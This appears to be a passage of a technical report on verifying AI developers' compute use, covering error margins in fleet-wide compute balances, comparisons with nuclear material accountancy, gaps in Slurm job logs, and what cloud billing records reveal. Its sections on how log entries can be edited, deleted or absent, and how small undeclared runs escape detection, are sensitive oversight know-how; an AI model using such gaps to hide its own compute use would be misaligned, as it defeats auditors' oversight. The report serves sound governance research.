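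The rule also overstates what the auditor can detect, for two reasons. First, an auditor who wants to catch omitted runs must set a second threshold below zero. Keeping the total false alarm rate at 5% then moves both thresholds out to 1.96 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable run becomes 3.6 standard deviations. Second, the bell curve describes errors that vary from one period to the next, and a systematic error does not. If the auditor's method always overstates losses by 2 million GPU-hours, that error could conceal an undeclared run of the same size in every period, and comparing many periods would not expose it.

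### Repeated operations and utilization

Developers often declare training runs in FLOP, which an auditor must convert into chip time for the balance.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, counting only the operations that training requires, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This can happen without dishonesty. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the work from about six operations per weight to about eight. If the run also repeats an eighth of its steps after failures, the total is 1.5 times the declared figure.

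If the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second of any kind, the declared figure accounts for 6.9 million GPU-hours, but the run occupied the chips for 10.4 million. Hardware utilization is 40% and model utilization is 27%. An auditor who works from the declared figure would find 3.5 million GPU-hours unexplained, about two standard deviations in the table above, and that one run would set off the alarm even though the developer hid nothing.

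The opposite mistake is as large. If an auditor accepts that every run repeats half its operations when some repeat none, the auditor attributes millions of GPU-hours to the declared work that it did not use. Baker and colleagues outline options for how to account for duplicated operations.

Small errors in utilization also become large across the whole fleet. If an auditor converts all declared uses to GPU-hours at 40% utilization but the true average is 39%, the estimate is about 3.4 million GPU-hours too low.

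### Spare chips and failures

The other terms in the balance can be large. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates the size of Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, at 536,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size of the reference developer's fleet.

Large training runs stop often because thousands of chips work in step and a fault in one can halt the rest. Engineers measure the effect with goodput, which NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* defines as the useful work completed toward training the model, as opposed to the raw throughput of the hardware. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account of the cluster, reports goodput above 85% for pretraining runs of its Muse Wonder model and above 90% for reinforcement learning. These are good results by engineering standards, but up to 15% of the chip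 time in pretraining still did no useful work. On a fleet the size of the reference developer's, each percentage point of goodput is 1.68 million GPU-hours, so an auditor who knew only that goodput was "above 85%" would not know it precisely enough to detect a small fine-tuning run.

Meta also holds chips in reserve. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying The Register's coverage, 64 chips in each linked group of 72 are at work and the other eight are hot spares, which take over when another chip fails. More than 11% of the cluster's chips are therefore either waiting or broken at any moment. The same policy at the reference developer would set aside about 56,000 chips, or 18.7 million GPU-hours in two weeks, which is 44,000 times case B. The example disclosure in Dean and Larsen puts all idle compute at 7%, including hot spares, downtime and racks not yet in use, but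 spares alone would exceed that at Prometheus.

The definition of goodput can also introduce an error. If a goodput of 85% refers to the 64 working chips in each group, useful work takes up about 76% of all installed chip time. If it refers to all 72 chips, the share is 85%. An auditor who misread the figure would be off by about 16 million GPU-hours, nearly ten times the standard deviation in the table.

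Failure rates also change too quickly for an auditor to rely on a standard figure. ServerNews reports that the first phase of Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 chips, and that Meta reduced this to about 11 over the following year. An auditor using the previous year's rate would have overestimated interruptions ninetyfold. Eleven a day is one interruption per 17,000 GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues give one per 47,000 GPU-hours for the Muse Wonder runs, and one per 54,000 after later fixes. The figures may come from different times or use different definitions of an interruption, and an auditor would have to find out which.

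At one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, the reference developer would have about 3,600 interruptions in two weeks. The compute each one wastes depends on the size of the job and how its software recovers. A job on 100,000 chips that stops completely for ten minutes loses nearly 17,000 GPU-hours, enough for 40 runs like case B. If the log records the stop only to the nearest minute, the rounding error can be as much as 830 GPU-hours, or about two such runs. Meta reduces the loss by training several copies of the model in parallel, so that a fault stops one copy while the others continue. An auditor therefore can't calculate losses from a count of failures without knowing how each job recovers.

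Chips also sit unused for reasons unrelated to faults. The two clusters in *Revisiting reliability* averaged 83% and 85% utilization over 11 months. At the reference developer, the two-percentage-point difference would be 3.4 million GPU-hours.

### Counting and converting chips

The United Nations brief argues that compute is quantifiable because inspectors can examine operations per second, memory and the links between devices. That is a good argument for measuring what a chip can do, but capacity also depends on how many chips were able to work in a given fortnight, which is harder to establish.

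A company may own chips that it can't switch on. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion worth every month afterward, although some of its data centers lacked the electricity to run them. Some racks were stored in warehouses. If 1% of the chips in the reference developer's purchase records were in this state, an auditor using those records would overstate capacity by 1.68 million GPU-hours, or one standard deviation of the whole balance. Recording those chips as idle would remove the error.

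Installed chips vary too. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn that operators find capacity less uniform than cloud companies make it appear. They say that in a fleet of more than 10,000 chips, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. At the same rate, the reference developer would have about 50 failures a day.

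The auditor must then convert different chips into a common unit, and the conversion depends on the work. An H200 counts as one H100 by arithmetic speed, but it reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can serve customers, so the auditor can reasonably count an H200 as 1.4 H100s for that work. With 100,000 H200s in the fleet, this choice changes the two-week capacity by about 14 million H100-equivalent hours.

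Much of this error cancels if the auditor uses the same ratio on both sides of the balance, so that an H200 counts as 1.4 both when it is available and when a job occupies it. But records don't always show which GPU model a job used. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page, which estimates what a university cluster would have cost to rent, notes this gap in its scheduler logs. The cluster had delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours so far in the year, less than the reference developer's fleet delivers in two hours. Even at that scale, nobody can use those logs to convert the hours exactly into a common unit. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would let outsiders see this error and correct for it.

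Outside estimates can also get a site's mix of chips wrong. Epoch AI estimated the compute at Prometheus from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, regulatory filings and other evidence, and inferred that the site uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Lee and colleagues describe two Nvidia platforms already in use there, one based on the older GB200, and a third on its way. An auditor with access to the site would get the mix right, but an intelligence agency relying on overhead images might not.

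### Estimating use from sensors

Baker and colleagues propose a version of the balance that depends less on the developer's own records. Inspectors rerun some of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to check that the developer described it accurately. Power meters or other physical sensors at the data center provide an estimate of total compute use, and the declared work must add up to that estimate.

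To connect the two sides, the inspectors need a model that predicts the best utilization a given job could reach on a given cluster and how much power the chips would draw. Baker and colleagues list this modeling as an open research problem, along with the sensors and server enclosures that show tampering. They think security features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, though many existing chips might need replacing first.

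The meter would be accurate enough to detect large violations. A good commercial electricity meter has an error of around 0.2%, which for the reference developer is 336,000 GPU-hours. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much computation the electricity was used for. Singh cites a December 2025 estimate that AI chips use about 40% of the electricity at a frontier data center at peak operation, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. If an auditor assumes 40% and the true share is 41%, the compute estimate changes by 2.5%, or about 4 million GPU-hours. Chips also draw power while idle, and two jobs that use the same power may perform different amounts of arithmetic. Power readings from single chips can help identify the kind of work, but they do not remove these errors from a fleet total.

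### False alarms for honest developers

An inspector worried about cheating will want to compare the highest plausible figure for the total compute the chips performed with the lowest plausible figure for what the declared jobs needed. Any real violation is then likely to show up, but so is ordinary inefficiency.

Suppose the reference developer runs its jobs at 34% utilization, and the inspector assumes that a competent company would reach 40%. The inspector would then expect the developer's declared work to take 114 million GPU-hours, when it actually took 134 million. The difference of 20 million GPU-hours is 12% of the fleet's capacity and 48,000 times the size of case B. To clear itself, the developer would have to show that its code was slow, which it may be reluctant to do in front of a government or a competitor's auditor. If the inspector accepts 34% instead, a developer that reaches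 40% would have 20 million GPU-hours that it could use for anything.

Even with no bias, a 5% false alarm rate is high for a test that auditors repeat. With a report every two weeks, an honest developer has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm over a year's 26 tests. To reduce that to about one false alarm in ten years, the auditor would have to raise the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.7 standard deviations. The smallest detectable run would then grow from 5.5 million to 7.2 million GPU-hours.

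*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI treaties, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. But a party that expects the verifier to excuse anomalies as malfunctions has less reason to comply. The essay proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it usually produces, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. A short relearning run would rarely trigger an investigation, because it does not change the residual enough to cause an alarm.

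Statistics can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable. In the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests. For AI, the article considers an agreement to declare training runs above a certain size, which negotiators could set to allow for some measurement error. A certifier checking an unlearning claim can't adjust the threshold this way, because the model and the method determine how much compute relearning takes.

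### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen hope to reach a 6% error, but this would require auditing measures beyond their baseline procedure. They consider the baseline too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat.

For the reference developer, an error of that size is about 24,000 times case B. Dean and Larsen present the 6% as a limit on the error, not a standard deviation. If it is the largest discrepancy the auditor could miss, the 3.3 rule gives a standard deviation of about 1.8%, somewhat worse than the 1% in the table. If it were a standard deviation, the smallest detectable run would be almost a fifth of the fleet's capacity.

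They do not treat the number as settled. In the version posted on their blog, they write that they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The disclosure they recommend would include an estimate of its own error rate and an account of any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, so in time there would be evidence of how accurate real audits are. Two of the problems that worry them most are the use of compute outside the company and the misclassification of capabilities research as something else. They note that both can occur without explicit deception. More precise meters would not fix either problem, because neither is a measurement error in the ordinary sense.

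Such a method misses small runs, but its designers can fairly reply that they built it to detect large shifts. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cut to capabilities research moves 45% of capacity, or 76 million GPU-hours at the reference developer, and an error of 6% is too small to hide it. The margin is much smaller for a company that has already slowed down. Dean and Larsen also discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research, and an error of 6% of total compute is two fifths of that cap.

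Even work on thousands of chips, the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind, would be hard to find in a single total for a developer this large. Two thousand chips running for two weeks use 672,000 GPU-hours, which is only 0.4 standard deviations in the table. Baker and colleagues' design does not depend on one total, because it also uses network taps and interviews with staff. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further and expects that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and serving, will not be enough.

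### Comparison with nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors have used the same kind of balance for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, they take the opening inventory, add receipts, and subtract shipments and the closing inventory. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. Even when no material has been diverted, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, using the same reasoning about false alarms and missed diversions that leads to the 3.3 rule.

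The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive with about 8 kilograms of plutonium. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, it expects the material balance to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the plutonium processed. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contains roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. One percent of that is 80 kilograms, so a single annual balance could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's measure.

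More frequent balances over smaller parts of the plant improve detection considerably, and smaller balance units would do the same for compute. But the gap for compute is much wider. With the same 1% error, the smallest detectable loss in the nuclear balance is 33 times the amount that matters, while the smallest detectable run in the compute balance is 13,000 times case B.

Plutonium is also easier to account for because it persists. If the numbers don't add up, inspectors can search the pipes, weigh the containers again and sometimes find the missing material. An auditor who finds an unexplained residual in GPU-hours can question the developer and read whatever records survive, but can't repeat the measurement because the hours have passed.

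Inspectors at large plants supplement the balance with seals on containers and equipment, and with cameras over the places where material could leave. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container, whether it held 8 kilograms or 80, so this evidence does not weaken as the plant gets larger. Inspectors then use the balance mainly to check that the seals and cameras have not missed something big.

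## Cluster schedulers and utilization records

Large clusters run a scheduler, a program that decides which job gets which chips and when, and that logs every job it starts. A one-hour job gets the same kind of entry as a three-month job, so the log, unlike a fleet-wide total, works equally well on a fleet of any size. A complete log of the reference developer's chips would therefore normally include case A, the 1.5 GPU-hour fine-tune, and case B, the 420 GPU-hour run on a trillion-parameter model. An auditor would still have trouble recognizing either one, because the entry shows who held which chips and for how long, but not which model the job changed or what text it trained on.

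### From submission to exit state

Many AI clusters schedule jobs with Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes six months of records from two clusters in Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme data center, one using Slurm and the other Kubernetes, with 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips between them.

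On Slurm, a researcher usually writes and submits a short script that requests a number of chips and names the program to run. The job waits in a queue until enough chips are free. Slurm then allocates servers, called nodes, which typically hold eight AI chips each, and starts the program. When the program ends, Slurm frees the nodes and completes the job's record.

SchedMD, which develops Slurm, lists more than 100 fields in its manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads these records. The table gives the ones an auditor would use most.

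| Step | Fields | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | User, Account, JobName, SubmitLine, WorkDir, Submit | Who submitted the job and when, the command they typed, and the folder they worked in |
| Allocation | AllocTRES, NodeList | The resources the job received and the nodes it ran on |
| Running | Start, End, Elapsed, Restarts | Times to the second, and how often Slurm restarted the job |
| Exit | State, ExitCode, FailedNode | How the job ended, and which node failed if one did |

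Slurm's job records have no field for the model or the training data. A researcher may mention them in the job's name or a comment, but Slurm does not require it.

Acme's researchers obtained each job's submission, start and end times, final status, requested resources and work directory from their scheduler database. Kubernetes holds similar information while a job runs, but it has no long-term accounting database, so the history depends on what the operator copies elsewhere.

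A job's exit state is a poor guide to what the job achieved. "Completed" means that the program finished without reporting an error, which an unlearning run can do without removing anything. A "cancelled" job may still have achieved its purpose, because researchers commonly set a high maximum number of training steps, watch the results and stop the job when the model no longer improves. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip cluster that one Japanese project used to adapt language models of about 70 billion parameters to medicine. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the time that chips were allocated, so an auditor who ignored them would miss most of the training on that cluster.

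### Utilization samples

The scheduler's record shows how long a job held its chips. Separate monitoring tools measure how hard the chips worked by reading counters at regular intervals. Slurm reads processor and memory use every 30 seconds by default. In SchedMD's *Ticket 14084*, a support engineer explains that a site can set the interval to zero, so that Slurm takes only one reading, when the job ends.

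Operators commonly monitor AI chips with Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Acme collected its readings every 15 seconds, and Harvard's Kempner AI cluster collects them every 60 seconds. Case A, which lasts about 11 minutes on eight chips, would produce 44 readings per chip at Acme and 11 at Harvard. The 36-second unlearning run estimated earlier for the TOFU benchmark could fall entirely between two readings at Harvard.

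Averages over a whole job can also mislead, especially for short jobs. Balamurugan and Bush (2026) found in *OmniPilot* that average chip activity on the Kempner cluster was 21% when they included startup time and 51% when they counted only the time jobs spent serving a model. The same correction raised average power from 132 to 189 watts. If an auditor compared the averages of a short fine-tune and a long one, part of the difference would come from startup.

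### Chip use without content

Balamurugan and Bush found the main limitation of these records while trying to build a tool that would advise users on which chips to choose for running language models. They hoped to learn from the history of about 500,000 Slurm jobs on the Kempner cluster, but could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a common program for running such models. The database recorded utilization and exit state, but not the model, the numerical precision or the speed in tokens per second. They concluded that this information was not enough to build the tool for the whole cluster, and used their own benchmark runs instead.

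An auditor would be missing the same information but might be able to read users' job scripts, which Balamurugan and Bush chose not to do for privacy reasons. A script names the program and often its settings, and a developer could let an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement. Slurm keeps scripts in its database only if the site has turned that option on. Even then, a script may only point to other files, which the researcher may have changed since the job ran.

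Job names help a little. Acme's researchers used them, along with the part of the organization each job came from, to sort jobs into pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and debugging. The researchers worked at or with the laboratory and had no reason to distrust the names, but they still could not classify some jobs. An outside auditor would depend on names that staff chose for their own convenience.

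*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in schedulers meant to allocate chips efficiently. They work from "a thin layer of structured metadata" and have no information about what the jobs are for. Some predict how long a job will take from recurring submissions, such as the same test repeated on each new version of a model. An auditor could use this regularity to exclude routine jobs from review, but a routine fine-tune can accidentally restore knowledge that was removed from a model.

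*ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system that keeps finer records on clusters of more than 10,000 chips. It runs inside each training process and records the duration of each training phase and every kernel (a small program that runs on the chip). It then condenses the kernel records into summaries of a few kilobytes per time window. These records would show much more about how a job ran, including whether it was training at all. But they may not distinguish a fine-tune on biology papers from one on tax law, because both may run exactly the same kernels.

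### How many jobs a large cluster runs

Several companies and laboratories have published logs, called traces, from their clusters. The table compares four of them, using totals compiled in the Acme study. The last column is calculated from those totals.

| Cluster | Year | AI chips | Jobs | Period | Average chips per job | Jobs per day per 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | 113,000 | 3 months | 1.9 | 500 |
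| SenseTime Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | 6 months | 3.7 | 2,900 |
| Alibaba PAI | 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | 2 months | 0.7 | 3,100 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory Acme | 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | 6 months | 6.3 | 1,300 |

The rates are not strictly comparable. Acme's total includes about 410,000 jobs that used no AI chips, and some of the older totals may include such jobs too. The three older clusters ran many kinds of machine learning, whereas the two Acme clusters were for language models. More recent figures are similar in scale. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that users of a single cluster, one of many in a large organization's data center, submitted over 28,000 jobs in a week and requested an average of 25 chips per job. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a shared university cluster where 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs in ten days.

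The error calculation for the fleet total used 100,000 jobs in two weeks, which is how many a cluster of 16,000 chips received. At the same rate per chip, the reference developer's 500,000 chips would run about 3 million jobs. Acme's rate, counting only jobs that used AI chips, would give 5.5 million. Larger companies probably run larger jobs, so the true number could be lower, but it is unlikely to be below a million.

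Most of these jobs are small. At Acme, the median job that used AI chips lasted two minutes, and fewer than 7% of jobs requested more than eight chips. In the Kubernetes cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94% of the chip time, while evaluation made up 92.9% and used 0.8%. Konishi and colleagues found the same imbalance in their smaller cluster, where 76.9% of jobs ran on a single node and used 1.8% of the allocated chip time.

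### Jobs that resemble cases A and B

Case A would look ordinary in any of these logs. If 76.9% of the reference developer's 3 million jobs per reporting period also ran on a single node, that would be about 2.3 million single-node jobs. Even if only one in ten of those lasted between five minutes and half an hour, about 230,000 jobs would resemble case A in both size and duration.

Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with LoRA, following the rules of the MLPerf benchmark suite. This took 28 minutes on eight chips (3.8 GPU-hours), within 2% of the time Nvidia reported for its own system. MLPerf's organizers did not verify the group's result. On 768 chips the benchmark took 76 seconds. The same fine-tuning task can therefore appear in a log as half an hour on one node or just over a minute on 96.

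Fewer jobs would resemble case B, since few use 256 chips at once. At the cluster Konishi and colleagues studied, 3.3% of jobs used 17 nodes or more, or at least 136 chips. The same share would give the reference developer about 100,000 such jobs in two weeks. Many would last much longer than case B. In Konishi and colleagues' data, 13.6% of jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week.

Large training runs also produce short jobs. Pretraining jobs at Acme often used more than 100 chips, but in both clusters fewer than 5% lasted more than a day, which the researchers attribute to frequent failures. A long run that stops and restarts can leave several log entries, some of which will show a few hundred chips working for an hour or two. An auditor looking for jobs resembling case B would find pieces of the developer's main pretraining runs.

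Konishi and colleagues report a median utilization of 23.4% for jobs on one node, because many of them prepare data or test models and keep the chips waiting. Fine-tuning usually keeps chips busier, so an auditor could set aside single-node jobs with low utilization. But researchers are always running other busy jobs on eight chips, and most of those are also fine-tunes or model tests.

### The base rate

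Suppose an auditor has a test that catches every relearning run in the job log and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs. The developer ran a million jobs during the period, and one of them was an undeclared relearning run.

The test flags the relearning run, along with about 10,000 (1%) of the other 999,999 jobs. A flagged job therefore has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the relearning run. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to clear each job, the flags from one two-week period take 2,500 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 31 people. With 3 million jobs and only one relearning run, the auditor would have 30,000 false flags and need more than 90 reviewers.

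A more accurate test produces proportionally fewer false flags. At a false flag rate of 0.01%, the million jobs give about 100 false flags, which one person could review in a few days. The rate would have to fall to one in a million for a flagged job to be as likely to be a real violation as a false alarm. Demonstrating such a rate would require testing millions of jobs whose purpose is already known.

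The calculation is also optimistic because not every innocent job is clearly innocent. Reviewers would have to test the model to decide whether a routine fine-tune had accidentally restored hazardous knowledge, and a 15-minute review would not be long enough for that.

This problem affects only the search for undeclared runs. To check whether a run was omitted, the auditor needs only the entry that the developer identifies.

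### Gaps in the log

The base-rate calculation assumes that every run has its own entry, but some do not. A researcher can ask Slurm for an interactive session, which allocates chips and lets the researcher type commands directly. The session appears in the log without a script, and its stored-script field reads "NONE". Slurm creates a separate entry for each step the researcher starts with Slurm's own launch command, but programs started in other ways appear only as part of the session.

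Long allocations cause a similar loss of detail. If a team holds eight chips for a week and runs dozens of experiments on them, the log may show a single job of 1,344 GPU-hours, of which Case A would be 0.1%. Teams have ordinary reasons to work this way, such as avoiding the queue between experiments.

Serving customers creates another gap in the records. A program that answers customers' requests may run for weeks under a single entry, often outside the log of research jobs. Acme's trace has no serving jobs because the laboratory ran its finished models on a separate cluster. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, serving customers takes 19% of compute. That share would be 32 million GPU-hours at the reference developer, and a research log alone would cover none of it.

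Jobs that share a node or a chip are also hard to separate. Alibaba's cluster let users request a fraction of a chip, which is why the average request in the table is below one. A meter that reads the whole chip can't divide its reading between two jobs using it at the same time. SchedMD warns that Slurm's energy figures likewise reflect a job's real consumption only if the job had exclusive use of its nodes.

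Operators can also set Slurm to delete job records past a certain age. According to Debian's copy of an older manual, the database keeps records indefinitely unless the operator sets such a limit, and the limit can be given in hours. SchedMD's current default settings do not archive job records before deleting them. A cluster that deletes records after three months would still have them for a two-week disclosure, but not for a certifier who arrives six months after the unlearning.

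In SchedMD's *Ticket 23818*, a user asked in October 2025 for a way to delete old stored scripts separately from job records. A SchedMD engineer replied that Slurm currently removes a script only after it has deleted the job's record, and that the company was considering a change. For now, an operator who uses Slurm's deletion feature to save space on scripts also has to delete the job records.

Some errors are accidental. Slurm occasionally loses track of a job and never closes its record. SchedMD's administration tool lists these "runaway" jobs and offers to fix them by setting the end time to the latest of the job's start, eligible and submission times and, by default, marking the job as completed. A job that ran for two days would then show no running time. This works for an operator who wants the totals to stop growing, but an auditor could not use the repaired entry to explain what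 the chips were doing.

The developer under audit also keeps the log. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, administrators can change several fields after a job has ended, including its comments and its recorded resources. Harvard stores each job's utilization statistics in one of these editable comments, and about 8% of jobs have no statistics. Ordinary system administration requires some editing, so a changed record is not in itself suspicious. If the developer sent the auditor a copy of each entry as soon as the job ended, the auditor could see later changes. These copies would not reveal jobs that never entered the log, and a comparison with the fleet total would reveal such jobs only if together they used millions of GPU-hours.

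A large developer has more than one log. By default, the sacct command shows ordinary users only their own jobs on one cluster, and even administrators must specify any other clusters they want to see. An auditor therefore needs a list of every cluster inside the audit perimeter and access to each one.

### The proposed workload database

The database that Dean and Larsen propose would fill some of the gaps in what logs record. Each research entry would list its owner, time window, code and datasets, and would link to the jobs and AI agents it started and to the agent that started it. Ordinary logs have little of this information. When an AI agent launches a training job, Slurm may record only the account the agent was using. With the links, an auditor could trace the job through the agent to the researcher who gave the agent its task.

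Dean and Larsen would also log inference, which is running a model instead of training it. Each entry would show the model, the number of tokens, and whether the conversation later goes into training. That last field matters for accidental relearning because customer conversations can bring hazardous text back into a model's training data. Entries for a company's own use of its models would link to any resulting research jobs.

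The added fields would reduce the number of jobs an auditor has to consider, which helps more than a modest improvement in the test. Suppose the reference developer runs 3 million jobs and one in 1,000 trains some version of the certified model. An auditor who could pick out those 3,000 jobs and apply the same test with a 1% false flag rate would have 30 false flags instead of 30,000, and one reviewer could clear those 30 in a day. The auditor could also read the dataset names for all 3,000 jobs.

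The proposed fields do not quite allow this. Dean and Larsen list the model as a field for inference and for misuse monitoring, but not for research jobs. One research entry in their illustration lists 96,000 GPU-hours, a training program and a dataset called "web-mix-v9", but no model. An auditor could probably find the model by reading the code the entry identifies, but doing so for 3 million jobs would be a large task. The most useful addition for a certifier would be two fields for the model each job loaded and the model it saved.

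A dataset's name also gives little indication of its contents. "Web-mix-v9" could include papers on viruses, and an auditor would need access to the text, or a trustworthy summary of it, to find out.

Missing entries are a further risk. A company could publish accurate shares of compute from a database that lacked hundreds of small runs, and an auditor who checked only those shares would have no reason to look for the missing runs.

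## Cloud billing records

The developer keeps the scheduler log, so an auditor who suspects missing entries needs a record that someone else keeps. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has billing records. These list which machines the developer rented and for how long, so they are good evidence that it rented a chip but usually weak evidence about any short run on that chip.

### What a bill contains

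A detailed cloud bill is a table with one line for each thing the customer used in each period. *Create your Cost and Usage Report*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests starting with columns for the cost, the account, the start date, the region, and an identifier for the resource, such as one rented machine. Other columns give the type of usage, the amount and the price. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* describes the full table, which can have 125 columns.

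The usage type in a billing record normally identifies the chip. In AWS Labs' *GPU Cost Allocation from CUR*, a guide for customers tracking each team's spending, a machine with eight H100s appears as "ml.p5.48xlarge". A bill can therefore supply the chip model that some scheduler logs lack.

Providers usually charge for machines by time. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units from days to months. Services that train or run a model for the customer often charge by the token instead.

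A provider may charge by the second but list the charges by the hour. AWS customers choose hourly, daily or monthly billing lines, and whether each machine gets its own line. At the finest setting, one machine running for 24 hours produces 24 lines (AWS, 2019). Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* also describes hourly windows, with an identifier, region and zone for each resource. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China describes a file of daily usage, and Microsoft's *Enterprise Agreement cost and usage details file schema* includes the account, its owner's email address and the subscription.

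An hourly billing line for a typical AI server covers eight GPU-hours. If the reference developer rented its whole fleet as such servers, two weeks would produce 21 million lines, a manageable amount of data. At the price AWS announced in 2019 for hourly detail in its viewer, one cent per 1,000 lines a month, those lines would cost about $210 a month.

For customers who use Kubernetes, AWS can divide a machine's cost among its pods, the small groups of containers in which Kubernetes runs programs. AWS's *Understanding split cost allocation data* describes three extra lines per pod per hour on machines with AI chips, covering the chips, the ordinary processors and the memory. Labels can give the name and type of the workload that started the pod. In a single pod, Case A, an eleven-minute run on eight chips, would produce three of these lines, or six if it ran across two clock hours.

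AWS bases these billing lines on the chips each pod requested, because it does not support measured use for these machines, although the lines look almost as detailed as a scheduler log. A pod that reserved eight chips and left them idle would look the same as one that trained on them for the same time.

Customers also control how far back their exports go. Google's detailed export starts no earlier than the beginning of the month before the customer enabled it, and it may have a gap for any period when the customer turned it off. According to AWS's *EC2-Instances (Elastic Compute Cloud) resource-level data at hourly granularity*, the online hourly view of single machines covers only the past 14 days. A certifier checking six months after an unlearning run would do better to ask the provider, which needs its own records to produce invoices. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider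 publishes exactly how it measures and invoices use, so outsiders can't tell how detailed those internal records are.

An auditor should compare chip-hours, not dollars. Google Cloud's billing export has separate codes for corrected usage, corrected prices, goodwill credits and compensation for outages. All four can change the cost, but only a usage correction changes the recorded chip time.

### Four ways to pay for a run

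A developer that rented one machine on demand for case A and then shut it down would leave a billing line showing about 0.18 hours of use. The amounts need not be whole hours, since AWS Labs' example bill has a total of 161.17 hours for one machine type. Case B, the fine-tune of a trillion-parameter model, would occupy 32 eight-chip machines for 98 minutes and produce 64 to 96 hourly lines. These lines would not show that the machines were training. If the machines were already on for other work, the lines would be the same with or without the run.

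With reserved capacity, the developer pays for days or months in advance, whether or not it uses the chips. Large developers have good reason to rent this way because they need many chips together for long periods. In AWS Labs' example, the eight-H100 machine type accumulated 725 hours in a month and cost $71,282, as one machine left on almost continuously would. Running case A on that machine at any point in the month would not change the hours or the cost.

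Some commitments are a promise to spend money rather than a rental of particular machines, and these leave more evidence. Google's export lists the fee for the commitment and a credit that offsets the fee as the customer uses the machines it covers. A customer who uses the whole commitment pays for its usage at the discounted price instead of paying the fee, so the total is the same as if it had used none. But the bill then also has usage lines, so an auditor with the detailed export could see when a machine started.

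AWS can report what runs on a machine that is always on. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* describes reports for its managed training clusters that break GPU-hours down by team and task. The reports have up to 180 days of history, according to AWS's *Observability for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod cluster orchestrated by Amazon EKS*. But according to AWS's *Generate reports*, the customer must set up the reporting and produce the reports, so they are more like the developer's own log than a bill.

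AWS Labs' method for clusters that use Slurm depends even more on the customer. It multiplies the hourly rate on the bill by GPU-hours from the customer's Slurm records. Its query for each project's cost counts only jobs that Slurm marked as completed and that have a project label in the comment field. At the Japanese cluster described earlier, this query would have missed most of the chip time, which went to jobs that users cancelled.

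Chips that the developer owns produce no cloud bill. The developer pays for the hardware once and for electricity every month. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, case B would add at most 590 kilowatt-hours to the reference developer's two-week consumption of 235 million kilowatt-hours. The developer may charge its own teams for chip time, but charges calculated from its job log will have the same gaps as the log.

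Managed fine-tuning services are the exception. The customer uploads training text and chooses a model, and the service does the training. These services commonly charge per token trained, so the bill includes a charge for the run itself. For case A, the bill would show 5 million tokens, and an auditor who knew the model's size could work out the FLOP. The service also handles the training text, which a company renting out bare machines normally can't see.

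A frontier developer is unlikely to send its own models to someone else's fine-tuning service, but it may sell such a service. Its invoices would then list each customer's fine-tune of an unlearned model, including any that accidentally restored the removed knowledge. A certifier could use those invoices to decide which versions of the model to test again.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | How case A changes the bill |
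|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Machine time, in seconds to hours | Adds about 0.18 machine-hours if the machine starts for the run, and nothing if it was already on |
| Reserved capacity | Days to months of access | No change in the total |
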